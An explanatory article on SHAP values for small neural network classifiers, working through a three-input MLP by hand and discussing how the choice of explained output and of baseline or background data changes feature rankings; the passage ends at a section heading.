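# SHAP values for small neural network classifiers: how to compute them and what their feature rankings can and cannot show

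## What a SHAP value measures

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) values divide a machine-learning model's output for one input among the features of that input. The method uses the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for sharing out a total that several players produced together. People mostly use SHAP values to rank features, and they take the features with the largest values to be the ones that mattered most. How far that reading holds depends on what the values measure, which is easier to examine in a small neural network because the arithmetic fits on a page.

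A classifier is a function that takes a list of numbers, called features, and returns a score for each of several classes, such as "spam" and "not spam". Some features are measured variables, like a patient's age or the length of an email. Others are activations, which are intermediate numbers that a researcher copies from a different neural network and feeds to the classifier.

A multilayer perceptron (MLP), one of the simplest neural networks that can do this job, is a stack of fully connected layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinear function, commonly ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For two classes, the top layer produces a single raw score, the logit. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns a logit z into a probability. A logit of 0 means 50%,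 a logit of 2.5 about 92%, and a logit of −4 about 2%.

Suppose an MLP returns a logit of 2.5 for an email, and we want to know how much each feature contributed. In a linear classifier, we could read this off directly because the logit is a sum with one term per feature. An MLP has no such terms. A hidden unit may stay at zero until two features are both high, so the effect of each feature depends on the other.

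Removing one feature at a time and recording how far the output moves can understate or overstate the features' combined contribution. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, show the first error with the expression "1 OR 1". Hiding either 1 leaves the answer certain to be 1, so both values look irrelevant and nothing accounts for the answer. AND produces the opposite error. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, use two features that yield an output of 1 together and 0 in every other case. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the two scores sum to 2 even though the output is only 1.

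### Averaging over orders of arrival

The Shapley value avoids both errors. To compute it, we start with every feature absent, add the features one at a time in some order, and credit each with the change in output when it is added. A feature's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. With AND, whichever feature is added second gets a credit of 1. Each feature is second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

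This procedure needs a model output for inputs with some features missing. A coalition is a subset S of the features that keep their actual values while the others count as absent, and the value function v(S) defines the model's output when only the features in S are present. An MLP needs a value for every feature, so v has to supply values for the absent ones. The simplest option is a baseline, a single reference input whose values replace those of the absent features.

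For a classifier with n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ (over all S without i) [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the change in output when i joins the coalition S. The first bracket looks forbidding but only counts orders. There are n! orders in all. The members of S can come before i in |S|! different sequences, and the remaining features can come after it in (n − |S| − 1)! sequences. The fraction is therefore the share of orders in which feature i arrives to find exactly the members of S already there. A SHAP value is the Shapley value of a feature when v comes from a model's output on one input, and it has the same units as that output.

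Why average in this way and not some other? The usual answer is a theorem that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Only one rule for dividing the total has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the values of all the features add up to the output with every feature present minus the output with none present.
- Symmetry: two features that always change the output by the same amount, whichever coalition they join, get equal values.
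- Null player: a feature that never changes the output, whichever coalition it joins, gets zero.
- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's value under it is the sum of its values under those two.

Shapley's games assign a worth of zero to the empty coalition. A classifier usually returns a non-zero score even when all its features are absent, so efficiency here means that the SHAP values sum to the difference between the score with all features present and the score with none. Naudot and colleagues point out that the rest of the theory still holds, because subtracting a constant from every v(S) doesn't change any marginal contribution.

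Symmetry and the null-player property are hard to object to. Additivity is more of a technical condition, and Naudot and colleagues set it aside because they never combine games. It is useful in an MLP because the logit is a sum over hidden units. The larger limitation is that the theorem identifies a unique division of the output for each value function v but provides no basis for choosing v. Two people can explain the same prediction of the same network with values that satisfy all four properties, yet report different numbers because they filled in the absent features differently.

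### A three-input network by hand

Take an MLP with three features, two hidden units and one logit (the worked network):

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

h2 = ReLU(x3)

z = 4·h1 + 2.5·h2 − 4

The input to explain is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0). For inputs of 0 and 1, the unit h1 works as an AND gate, because x1 + x2 − 1 is above zero only when both features are 1. The unit h2 copies x3. Three features make eight coalitions, and evaluating each one takes one run of the network.

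| Features present | Input to the network | h1 | h2 | Logit v(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| x1 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| x2 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| x3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| x1, x2 | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| x1, x3 | (1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| x2, x3 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1.5 |
| x1, x2, x3 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |

The logit rises from −4 to 2.5, so there are 6.5 units to divide among the three features. The features can be added in six orders, and each row below shows how much the logit changes as each feature is added.

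| Order of arrival | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x2, x3 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| x1, x3, x2 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| x2, x1, x3 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| x2, x3, x1 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| x3, x1, x2 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 |
| x3, x2, x1 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| Average (SHAP value) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |

The subset formula gives the same result. The four coalitions without x1 are the empty one, {x2}, {x3} and {x2, x3}, with weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Adding x1 to these changes the logit by 0, 4, 0 and 4, so φ1 = 4/6 + 4/3 = 2.

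This small example shows all four properties. The values sum to 6.5, as efficiency requires. x1 and x2 have identical roles in the network, so they get equal values. A fourth feature with a weight of zero into both hidden units would get a value of zero. Additivity simplifies the calculation because each hidden unit's term can be handled separately. The term 4·h1 depends only on x1 and x2, so its contribution of 4 is split into 2 for each, and 2.5·h2 depends only on x3, which gets the full 2.5.

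The SHAP value of 2 for x1 is an average over situations that are mostly unlike the one the network was in. Adding x1 moves the logit by 4 if x2 is already present and by 0 if it isn't, so no coalition gives a change of 2. Adding x3 moves the logit by 2.5 whatever order the features are added in, so its SHAP value equals its effect in every coalition.

The values also apply only to this input. At the input (1, 0, 1), with the same baseline, h1 stays at zero in every coalition. The SHAP values are then 0, 0 and 2.5, although the network's weights are the same and x1 still equals 1. Describing the network in general requires combining values from many inputs.

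### From game theory to SHAP

Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" and applies it to economic bargains involving landlords, peasants and glove traders. In the glove market, each trader starts with one left or right glove, and a matched pair sells for a dollar. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of the left glove gets 2/3 of the dollar and the owners of the right gloves get 1/6 each. A competitive market would price the right gloves at zero because one is surplus, and the group would still earn the dollar if one were removed. The Shapley value gives each right-glove owner 1/6 because, in one of the six possible orders of arrival, that trader arrives after the left glove and before the other right glove. SHAP gives redundant features in a classifier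 credit for the same reason.

Statisticians used the Shapley value for linear regression in the early 2000s. The textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with first using it to explain single predictions. Their 2010 method works for any classifier. It treats the features as players and defines the worth of a coalition as the expected prediction when only those features are known, minus the expected prediction when none are. Take 1 OR 1 as an example, with all four combinations of 0 and 1 equally likely. The expected answer is 3/4 when neither input is known. Knowing that either input is 1 raises it to 1, so the two inputs split the increase of 1/4 equally and get 1/8 each.

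Štrumbelj and Kononenko reach this result in a second way. They break the change in prediction into interactions, one for each subset of features. A subset's interaction is whatever it contributes beyond the contributions of its smaller parts. They then split each interaction equally among the subset's members and prove that each feature's total is its Shapley value. In the worked network, only two interactions differ from zero: 4 for x1 and x2 together, and 2.5 for x3 alone. The SHAP values are therefore 2 for x1, 2 for x2 and 2.5 for x3. In 1 OR 1, the interaction is −1/4 because the two values together contribute less than the sum of their separate contributions.

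Štrumbelj and Kononenko tested the method on 23 datasets with eight kinds of classifier, including an MLP. In one example, they explained predictions for an adult woman travelling third class on the Titanic. A naive Bayes classifier, which treats the features as independent within each class, gave her a 67% chance of survival. The MLP gave her a lower chance, and its explanation showed a much larger negative contribution from the third-class ticket. The explanations differed for the same passenger because they described different classifiers. In another test, the MLP overfitted a synthetic dataset in which every feature was irrelevant to the label. Its accuracy was 0.5, no better than chance, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko note that the method still describes what such a model has learned, whether or not it is correct. That is sensible for an explanation of a model, but it means that large contributions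 are not a sign that the classifier has found anything real.

The name SHAP arrived with Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, following a shorter paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016), that had extended Štrumbelj's approach. By then there were several competing ways to explain a prediction. Lundberg and Lee observed that six of them produce an explanation of the same form: a constant φ0 plus one number φᵢ for each feature that is present. They called this family additive feature attribution methods. Its members were

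- LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs in the neighbourhood of one input;
- DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through a neural network, measured against a reference input;
- layer-wise relevance propagation, which is equivalent to DeepLIFT with all the reference activations set to zero;
- Shapley regression values, which require retraining a linear model on every subset of features;
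- Shapley sampling values, which avoid the retraining by averaging over samples from the training data;
- Quantitative Input Influence, whose sampling scheme is nearly identical.

Lundberg and Lee then proved that only one member of the family, the Shapley value, has all three of the following properties. Local accuracy means that the attributions add up to the model's output. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets zero. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature's contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, the feature's attribution does not fall. LIME with its usual heuristic settings and DeepLIFT in its original form must therefore break local accuracy or consistency in some cases. For v, Lundberg and Lee chose the model's expected output given the features that are present, which they approximated under simplifying assumptions.

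They also asked participants on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk to read short stories and divide the credit for an outcome. In one story, a patient had both fever and cough. The sickness score was 2 for both symptoms together, 5 for only one of them, and 0 for neither. Fever adds 5 if it comes first and subtracts 3 if it comes after the cough, so its Shapley value is the average, 1, and so is the cough's. In the other story, three men answered 5, 4 and 0 questions correctly and together earned a dollar for each correct answer of the best scorer. Their Shapley values are 3, 2 and 0 dollars. The most common human answers, among 30 people for the first story and 52 for the second, agreed much better with SHAP than with competing methods. This is decent evidence about how people like to split credit in games with two or three players, but little evidence about classifiers with hundreds of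 inputs, where nobody has an intuition to compare with.

Fever has a positive SHAP value for the sickness score, yet curing the fever would raise the patient's score from 2 to 5.

### What researchers explain with SHAP values

In interpretability research, the study of how neural networks arrive at their outputs, SHAP values are used on three kinds of classifier input. The most traditional is a table of measured variables. *PHRBench* (2026), a benchmark of how language models reason after a hallucination (a fluent but false statement), fits a predictor to 24 measured features of the prompts. It ranks the features by mean absolute SHAP value, which is the average size of a feature's SHAP value across inputs, ignoring sign. Total prompt length ranks first with 20.75% of the total, followed by two other measures of length at just under 9% each. Whether the hallucination violates a rule of the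 subject area accounts for 7.40%. *PHRBench* explicitly warns that these shares describe the fitted predictor and are not causal effects.

SHAP values are often used to explain classifiers that detect hallucinations. *Latent Debate* (2025) computes features that describe disagreement inside a language model, trains a tree-based classifier on them to predict hallucination, and finds the strongest SHAP values for disagreement in the middle layers. *TPA* (2025) does something similar with features derived from a model's token probabilities. It finds that high values of one feature, LN_NUM, push the classifier for Llama2-7B towards predicting hallucination, but have the opposite effect in the classifier for Llama2-13B, a larger model of the same family. A SHAP value explains only the classifier it was computed from, and even its sign may not hold for a classifier built for a similar language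 model.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a larger model's activations as its features, and researchers train it to find out what information those activations contain. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) trained a probe to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites them as a long list of mostly zero numbers, each of which ideally tracks one recognisable concept. They kept 116 of the 32,768 numbers in the list. The probe was an MLP with a single hidden layer of 32 ReLU units, the same structure as the worked network apart from its size. It classified 73.5% of the validation sentences correctly, and they computed SHAP values on its logit for 2,000 held-out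 sentences. These values divide the probe's logit among the features, but the researchers mainly wanted to know what GPT-2 does with those features, so they ran separate interventions on GPT-2.

Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, used MLP probes to detect whether a language model's own answer to a trivia question is correct. They appended the word "True" or "False" to the answer and trained the probe to predict whether that word fits. For the SHAP analysis they compressed the 2,304 activations of the model Gemma-2-2b-it to 576 directions, which reduced the probe's accuracy very little. The credit was spread widely. Covering 90% of the total absolute SHAP value took roughly half of the features (about 270 to 290 of the 576 directions, and about 1,200 to 1,330 of the 2,304 activations in the uncompressed probes). A list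 of the top ten features from such a probe would leave out hundreds of features that contribute to its output.

The features can also be tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* explains that a language model is a classifier because it assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text. For the prompt "Is this the Krusty Krab?", one model assigned the token "No" a probability of about 36%. With "No" as the class to explain, one can switch the prompt's tokens on and off and compute a Shapley value for each.

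Mohammadi (2024) does this for simulated market research in *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference*, a working paper since extended to newer models. A language model chooses between flight A ($200, five hours) and flight B ($350, two hours). The players are the 49 pieces of the prompt, each replaced by a placeholder until it joins, and the output is the log-odds of answering "A" rather than "B". For the model Muse Glimmer, the two prices and two travel times together received 11.2% of the credit, measured by absolute value. The most influential piece was the letter "B" in the instruction to answer with a single letter. Across sixteen versions of the question, the four models' median shares for prices and times ranged from 8.6% (Muse Glimmer) to 37.7%.

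When Mohammadi removed a single price or travel time from the complete prompt, the answer shifted by several times that piece's Shapley value. The Shapley value is smaller because it averages over thousands of incomplete prompts, in which a price stands among placeholders and means little. The prices' small Shapley values therefore don't show that the model barely used them. Mohammadi reports the Shapley value of each piece alongside the effect of removing it from the complete prompt and the effect of adding it on its own.

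Shapley's theorem assumes that v(S) is a fixed number, but a language model that samples its replies can give different outputs for the same coalition. Naudot and colleagues show that efficiency then fails. In the sum of all the features' Shapley values, the output for each intermediate coalition should appear with a plus sign and a minus sign and cancel, but two separate draws may differ. They fix this by storing the first output for every coalition and reusing it. An MLP with fixed weights returns the same logit every time, so its exact SHAP values always satisfy efficiency.

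## Choosing which output of the classifier to explain

For a single input, an MLP gives a logit, a probability and, after we apply a threshold, a yes-or-no decision. If we know the true label, we can also compute a loss, the penalty that training is designed to reduce. Any of these can be the output in v(S), and each one defines a different game with its own SHAP values. Switching from the logit to the probability can change the order of the features because the conversion is nonlinear, unlike a conversion from pounds to kilograms.

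### Logit or probability

When we explain the logit of the example network, the SHAP values of x1, x2 and x3 are 2, 2 and 2.5, so x3 ranks first. To explain the probability instead, we apply the logistic function to each coalition's logit. The eight coalitions have only four distinct logits, −4, −1.5, 0 and 2.5, which become probabilities of 0.018, 0.182, 0.5 and 0.924. Averaging each feature's contribution over the six orders in which the features can be added gives SHAP values of about 0.328, 0.328 and 0.251. They sum, up to rounding, to the total rise in probability of 0.906, and x3 now ranks last.

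The logistic function is steep near a logit of 0 and almost flat far from it. Adding x3 always raises the logit by 2.5, but in four of the six orders x3 is added before x1 and x2 are both present. In those orders the logit moves from −4 to −1.5, along the flat part of the curve, and the probability rises by only 0.164. In the other two orders the logit moves from 0 to 2.5 and the probability rises by 0.424. The average over all six orders is 0.251.

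Whichever of x1 and x2 is added later raises the logit by 4. In four of the six orders, x3 has already been added, so the logit rises from −1.5 to 2.5, across the steep middle of the sigmoid, and the probability rises by 0.742. In the other two orders, the logit rises from −4 to 0 and the probability rises by 0.482. The average rise in probability is 0.655, which x1 and x2 split equally.

Both rankings are correct, but one explains the logit and the other explains the probability. The logistic function makes x3 interact with the other two features, because the same change in logit changes the probability by a different amount depending on the starting logit. When explaining the probability, we also can't treat each hidden unit separately, because the probability, unlike the logit, is not a sum over hidden units.

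### Very confident networks

Small networks often become extremely confident. Once an MLP classifies all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further just by making its logits larger. Suppose training multiplies the worked network's logit by some factor and changes nothing else. The logit's SHAP values grow by the same factor, so their ranking stays as it was. The SHAP values of the probability change their proportions:

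| Logit multiplied by | Logit: x1, x2, x3 | Probability: x1, x2, x3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2.5 | 0.328, 0.328, 0.251 |
| 2 | 4, 4, 5 | 0.399, 0.399, 0.196 |
| 4 | 8, 8, 10 | 0.416, 0.416, 0.168 |
| ever larger factors | no limit | 0.417, 0.417, 0.167 |

In the limit, the probability is 0 for every coalition with a negative logit and 1 for every coalition with a positive logit. The probability then equals the yes-or-no decision, so the SHAP values depend only on which side of the threshold each coalition falls on.

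The limiting values are sensitive to small changes in the network's constant because the coalition {x1, x2} has a logit of exactly 0 and so stays at 0.5. If the constant were −3.9 instead of −4, that coalition would end up at 1, x3 would never change the decision, and the limits would be 0.5, 0.5 and 0. With a constant of −4.1, only the full coalition would reach 1, and each feature would get 1/3. The logit's SHAP values are 2, 2 and 2.5 in all three cases, because the constant cancels when one coalition's logit is subtracted from another's.

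Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, tested how often the choice of output changes the explanation. They compared the logit, the probability and the decision for logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features, simulating a million inputs for each setting. When the features' contributions to the logit had standard deviations of 2 and 1, around an average logit of 1, the logit and the probability gave SHAP values of opposite sign in 10.7% of the sample and a different top feature in 5.5%. With standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.01, both rates fell below 0.3%, because the logistic curve is nearly straight over the range of the data. With standard deviations of 200 and 100, the rates rose to 21.3% and 6.9%, and the probability agreed almost perfectly with the decision.

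The differences in sign are more surprising. In this model, a feature at its average value gets a SHAP value of zero on the logit, but a positive one on the probability if the average logit is positive. This is because uncertainty about the features pulls the expected probability towards 50%, and learning any feature's value, even an average one, removes some of that uncertainty. Logistic regression has no hidden units, so all of these disagreements come from the output curve. An MLP adds its own interactions, so the percentages don't carry over to it directly.

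### The softmax ambiguity

For a network with a single logit, the logit is usually the steadier choice. Many classifiers instead have one logit per class and turn the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, even if that amount depends on the input.

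Two networks can return identical probabilities for every input and still have different SHAP values for their logits. For example, suppose two networks each have two features, x1 and x2, and two classes, A and B. The plain network has logits (x1, 0), and the shifted network has logits (x1 + 5·x2, 5·x2). Their probabilities are always the same, and x2 has no influence on them. At the input (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the SHAP values for class A's logit are (1, 0) in the plain network and (1, 5) in the shifted one. Someone who explained that logit in the shifted network would report x2 as five times as important as x1.

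In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) made this argument about gradients, which measure how fast a logit changes as each input changes. They concluded that individual logits are "meaningless on their own". The argument also applies to SHAP values because they are additive, so adding a function g to a logit adds g's SHAP values to the logit's.

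Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated this in a real image classifier, VGG19. They summed the activations at the top-left corner of its last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added it to every logit. The network's predictions stayed the same. But when they applied Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to the logits, the heatmaps now highlighted the top-left corner, whether the object was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Heatmaps computed from the probabilities did not change.

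That was deliberate tampering, but ordinary training doesn't rule out a milder version. *Understanding Invariance via Feedforward Inversion of Discriminatively Trained Classifiers* (2021) points out that training doesn't push a softmax classifier to relate shifts shared by all logits to the input in any systematic way. In a small MLP, the loss gradients on the logits always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the average of the weight vectors that feed them. This average keeps its random initial value, which affects every SHAP value computed for a single logit. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, shrinks the average because it adds to the penalty without reducing the classification loss.

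Still, a single logit in a trained network can carry meaningful information. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesized that gradients of single logits look so sensible because the logits also contain an implicit model of what inputs of each class look like. In their experiments on small colour images, gradient explanations improved when they trained the network to make this implicit model fit the data better, and got worse when they trained it to make the fit worse. If they are right, a single logit's SHAP values partly describe how typical the input is, rather than why the network prefers one class to another.

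We can fix this by explaining the difference between two logits. Class A's logit minus class B's is x1 in both networks, with SHAP values of (1, 0). If we already have SHAP values for each logit, computed with the same baseline, we can just subtract them: (1, 5) − (0, 5) = (1, 0). The worked network doesn't have this problem because its single logit is the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which already compares the two classes.

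With three or more classes, we have to choose what to compare the target class's logit with. In a classifier for cats, dogs and cars, fur may raise the logits for cat and dog equally. It then gets no credit for "cat rather than dog" and a lot for "cat rather than car". Comparing a logit with the average of all the logits also removes any shift shared by all of them, and suits a question about one class in general. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define the function to explain in a multi-class problem as the target class's logit, which doesn't resolve the ambiguity. They mainly recommend reporting an attribution together with the assumptions behind it, which would at least let a reader notice the ambiguity.

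### Explaining the loss

None of these outputs depends on whether the classifier is right. The loss does, and the usual choice is cross-entropy, which is −ln of the probability the classifier gives to the true label. If v(S) is the reduction in loss from having the features in S present rather than none, a positive SHAP value means the feature helped reduce the loss.

If the true label of the worked input is 1, the SHAP values for the log-probability of the true label are about 1.095, 1.095 and 1.749, and x3 ranks first. If the true label is 0, they are about −0.905, −0.905 and −0.751, so all three features lower that log-probability, and x3 lowers it least. Subtracting the second set of values from the first gives the SHAP values for the logit, 2, 2 and 2.5, because the logit equals ln p − ln(1 − p).

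Suppose a test set contains many emails with these feature values, and 40% of them are spam (label 1). Averaging the loss values over these emails gives x1 and x2 about −0.105 each and x3 about 0.249. On its own, x3 raises the predicted probability from 0.018 to 0.182, closer to the true 40%. Adding x1 and x2 raises it to 0.924, which is far too high. The logit's SHAP values are all positive for these emails, so they don't show that x1 and x2 make the predictions worse.

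*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) developed this idea into SAGE (Shapley additive global importance). For a fixed model, SAGE's value function is the reduction in expected loss over the data distribution when the model has the features in S, compared with always giving its mean prediction. By additivity, a feature's SAGE value is the average, over all examples, of its SHAP values for the loss. Covert and colleagues estimated SAGE values directly by sampling, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every example and then averaging.

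The SAGE paper tested whether the summed importance of a set of features predicts how well a model does when trained on that set alone. Models were retrained on several thousand feature subsets for each of five datasets. SAGE was best or close to best on all five, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.99, but the margins were often tiny. On MNIST (images of handwritten digits), where the model was an MLP, SAGE reached 0.4868 and training a separate predictor on each pixel reached 0.4865. The test didn't include mean absolute SHAP values, the ranking most people use, so it doesn't show how much better SAGE is than that ranking.

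Covert and colleagues gave a more persuasive demonstration using corrupted data. They took a model that predicts the results of a bank's marketing calls and shifted the month feature by one in a test set. The model's accuracy fell, and the SAGE value for month was much lower than on the validation data, so the faulty feature could be identified.

Exact SAGE draws absent features from their distribution given the present ones. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) warns that Shapley values can then credit features the model doesn't use, because they correlate with features that matter. The sampling method of Covert and colleagues ignores those correlations when it fills in absent features, and they note that this ties the values more closely to the model's mechanism.

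### Matching the output to the question

Kumar and Chandran recommend choosing the output according to what the model is for. A bank that estimates its default rate should explain the probability, and a bank that accepts or rejects applications should explain the decision. However, SHAP values for the decision jump at the threshold, so two nearly identical applicants on either side of it can get very different explanations. The choices below extend their advice to the other outputs.

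| Question | Output to explain |
|---|---|
| What made the network favour this class over that one? | Difference between the two logits, or the logit if there is only one |
| What moved the probability that the user sees? | Probability |
| What put this case over the threshold? | Decision |
| Which features make the predictions more accurate? | Loss, averaged over labelled data (SAGE) |

In practice, the software's defaults often determine which output is explained. Most people compute SHAP values with the Python library shap. By default, its main interface, `Explainer`, explains whatever number the supplied function returns, according to SHAP's documentation. `KernelExplainer` has the same default. The SHAP values are therefore in probability units if the function returns probabilities and in logit units if it returns logits.

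`DeepExplainer`, which is specific to neural networks, takes the network and explains its output layer, one output at a time. Those outputs are probabilities if the programmer included the final sigmoid or softmax in the network, and logits otherwise. According to the documentation that bips-hb publishes for a separate package, people often omit the last activation, especially softmax. When softmax is omitted, each explanation is of a single logit, which is ambiguous.

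For tree-based classifiers, `TreeExplainer` by default explains log-odds for XGBoost and LightGBM but probabilities for scikit-learn's random forests. Two people using the default settings with different models can therefore rank features on different scales. Users can also set `TreeExplainer` to explain the loss.

`Explainer` and `KernelExplainer` offer a "logit" link for functions that return probabilities. With this link, they average the probabilities and then express the explanation in log-odds. This gives the same values as explaining the logit directly when there is a single baseline, but generally not when there are several reference inputs. For example, the worked network's mean logit over (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1) is −0.75, but its mean probability of 0.471 converts to a logit of about −0.12.

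The link also fails for very confident networks, since a probability of exactly 0 or 1 has an infinite logit. The GitHub bug report *KernelShap returns no explanations when link='logit'* describes an error in which one such prediction left a whole batch without explanations. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the logistic function rounds to exactly 1 at a logit of 17.5, which is only seven times the worked network's logit. Passing the library a function that returns the logit avoids the problem.

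## Choosing what replaces an absent feature

An MLP needs a number for every input, so we have to decide what replaces an absent feature before we can compute v(S). Using zero is also a choice, because the MLP processes zero like any other value. Sarpong and Commey say this choice is often the most consequential one in the method.

### A single baseline

Write x_S for the values of the features in coalition S, taken from the input we want to explain, and A for the set of absent features. With a baseline b, the value function is

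v(S) = f(x_S, b_A)

where f is the output we chose to explain and b_A holds the baseline's values for the absent features. The calculation involves no randomness, and the hard part is picking b. So far the baseline for the worked network has been (0, 0, 0). The table adds two others, for the same input (1, 1, 1).

| Baseline | Logit at the baseline | x1 | x2 | x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | −4 | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
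| (0, 1, 0) | −4 | 4 | 0 | 2.5 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | −2.75 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |

With a baseline of (0, 1, 0), x2 has the same value in the baseline as in the input, so adding it never changes the output, and x1 gets all the credit for the AND gate. With a baseline of 0.5 for every feature, x3 drops from first to last in the ranking.

People often replace an absent feature with zero or with its average. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) shows how arbitrary zero can be, using a linear model of height, weight and gender. If the programmer codes male as 0, gender gets a SHAP value of 0 for a man. If the programmer codes male as 1 and adjusts the model to keep its predictions the same, gender gets −10. Using the average avoids this problem because the average changes with the coding. But it compares the man with someone half male and half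 female, who doesn't exist in the dataset.

Zero can also be a drastic value. *OperatorSHAP* (2026) deals with networks that simulate physical fields, where zero heat is an ordinary state but zero permeability stops fluid from flowing through that part of the material. It recommends using the mean when zero would be drastic. It also reports that the zero and mean baselines got nearly the same scores for faithfulness to the model on two simulation problems, so these scores may not show which baseline to choose.

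Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, see the freedom to pick a baseline as partly an advantage. For example, a rejected loan applicant can't change their age. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a value of zero and the explanation covers only things the applicant could change. They also accept that often no single baseline is compelling, and in that case they suggest averaging over many.

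### Averaging over a background dataset

The marginal value function does this averaging. It draws the absent features from a background dataset without regard to the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) ] ≈ (1/K) Σₖ f(x_S, b_A⁽ᵏ⁾)

Here X is a random row of the background and b⁽¹⁾ to b⁽ᴷ⁾ are the K rows we use. For each row, the software keeps the present features from the input, copies the absent ones from the row, and runs the network. It then averages the K outputs. Because Shapley values are additive, we get the same result if we compute SHAP values with each row as the single baseline and average them. With only the rows (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) in the background, the worked network's SHAP values are 3, 1 and 2.5, halfway between the first two rows of the table above.

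All the absent features come from the same row, so this procedure preserves their correlations with one another and breaks only their correlations with the present features. A variant draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features and can change the sum of the SHAP values. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example f = x1·x2, where half the data is (0, 0) and half is (1, 1). The average output over real rows is 0.5. Separate draws also produce (0, 1) and (1, 0), which lowers the average to 0.25, so the SHAP values at the input (1, 1) sum to 0.75 instead of 0.5. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), an audit of Shapley methods, analysts rated this variant the clearest of those they saw, although it worsens the problem of unrealistic inputs.

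*RelShap* (2026) gives a general value function that covers many published methods. These methods differ only in the distribution they use to replace absent features.

### Respecting the correlations

The conditional value function draws the absent features from their distribution given the present ones:

v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_A) | X_S = x_S ]

Conditional averaging takes the model's average output over all cases that share the present features' values. Suppose a model uses age and whether someone holds a driving licence. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) points out that marginal averaging can pair a licence with an age below 16. Conditional averaging avoids this because, when "holds a licence" is present, it draws ages only from licence holders.

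If all the features are independent of one another, the two versions give identical SHAP values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives a small example of how the values can differ when features are dependent. In it, x1 and x2 record the same toss of a fair coin, so both are 0 or both are 1. The model is f = x1, which doesn't use x2, and the input is (1, 1).

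| Features present | Marginal v(S) | Conditional v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| x1, x2 | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x2 alone is present. The marginal version still draws x1 at random, so its average output is 0.5. In the conditional version, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1, so the output is 1. SHAP averages each feature's contribution over the two orders in which the features can be added. In the marginal version, x1 adds 0.5 in both orders and x2 adds nothing, so the SHAP values are (0.5, 0). In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so the values are (0.25, 0.25).

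So the conditional version gives x2 half the credit, even though the model ignores it. This doesn't violate the null-player property, because that property applies to the value function v, and the conditional v changes when x2 is added first. But most people who read "a feature that never contributes gets zero" will assume it refers to the model f.

Imperfect correlation has a weaker version of the same effect. Rozenfeld works it out for a linear model β1x1 + β2x2 whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. The conditional SHAP value of x1 is

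φ1 = β1x1 + (ρ/2)(β2x1 − β1x2)

If the model does not use x1, then β1 = 0 and the formula gives x1 a conditional SHAP value of ρβ2x1/2. With ρ = 0.9, β2 = 1 and the input (1, 1), that value is 0.45, and x2 gets 0.55. The marginal SHAP values are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2.

### The argument that setting an input is an intervention

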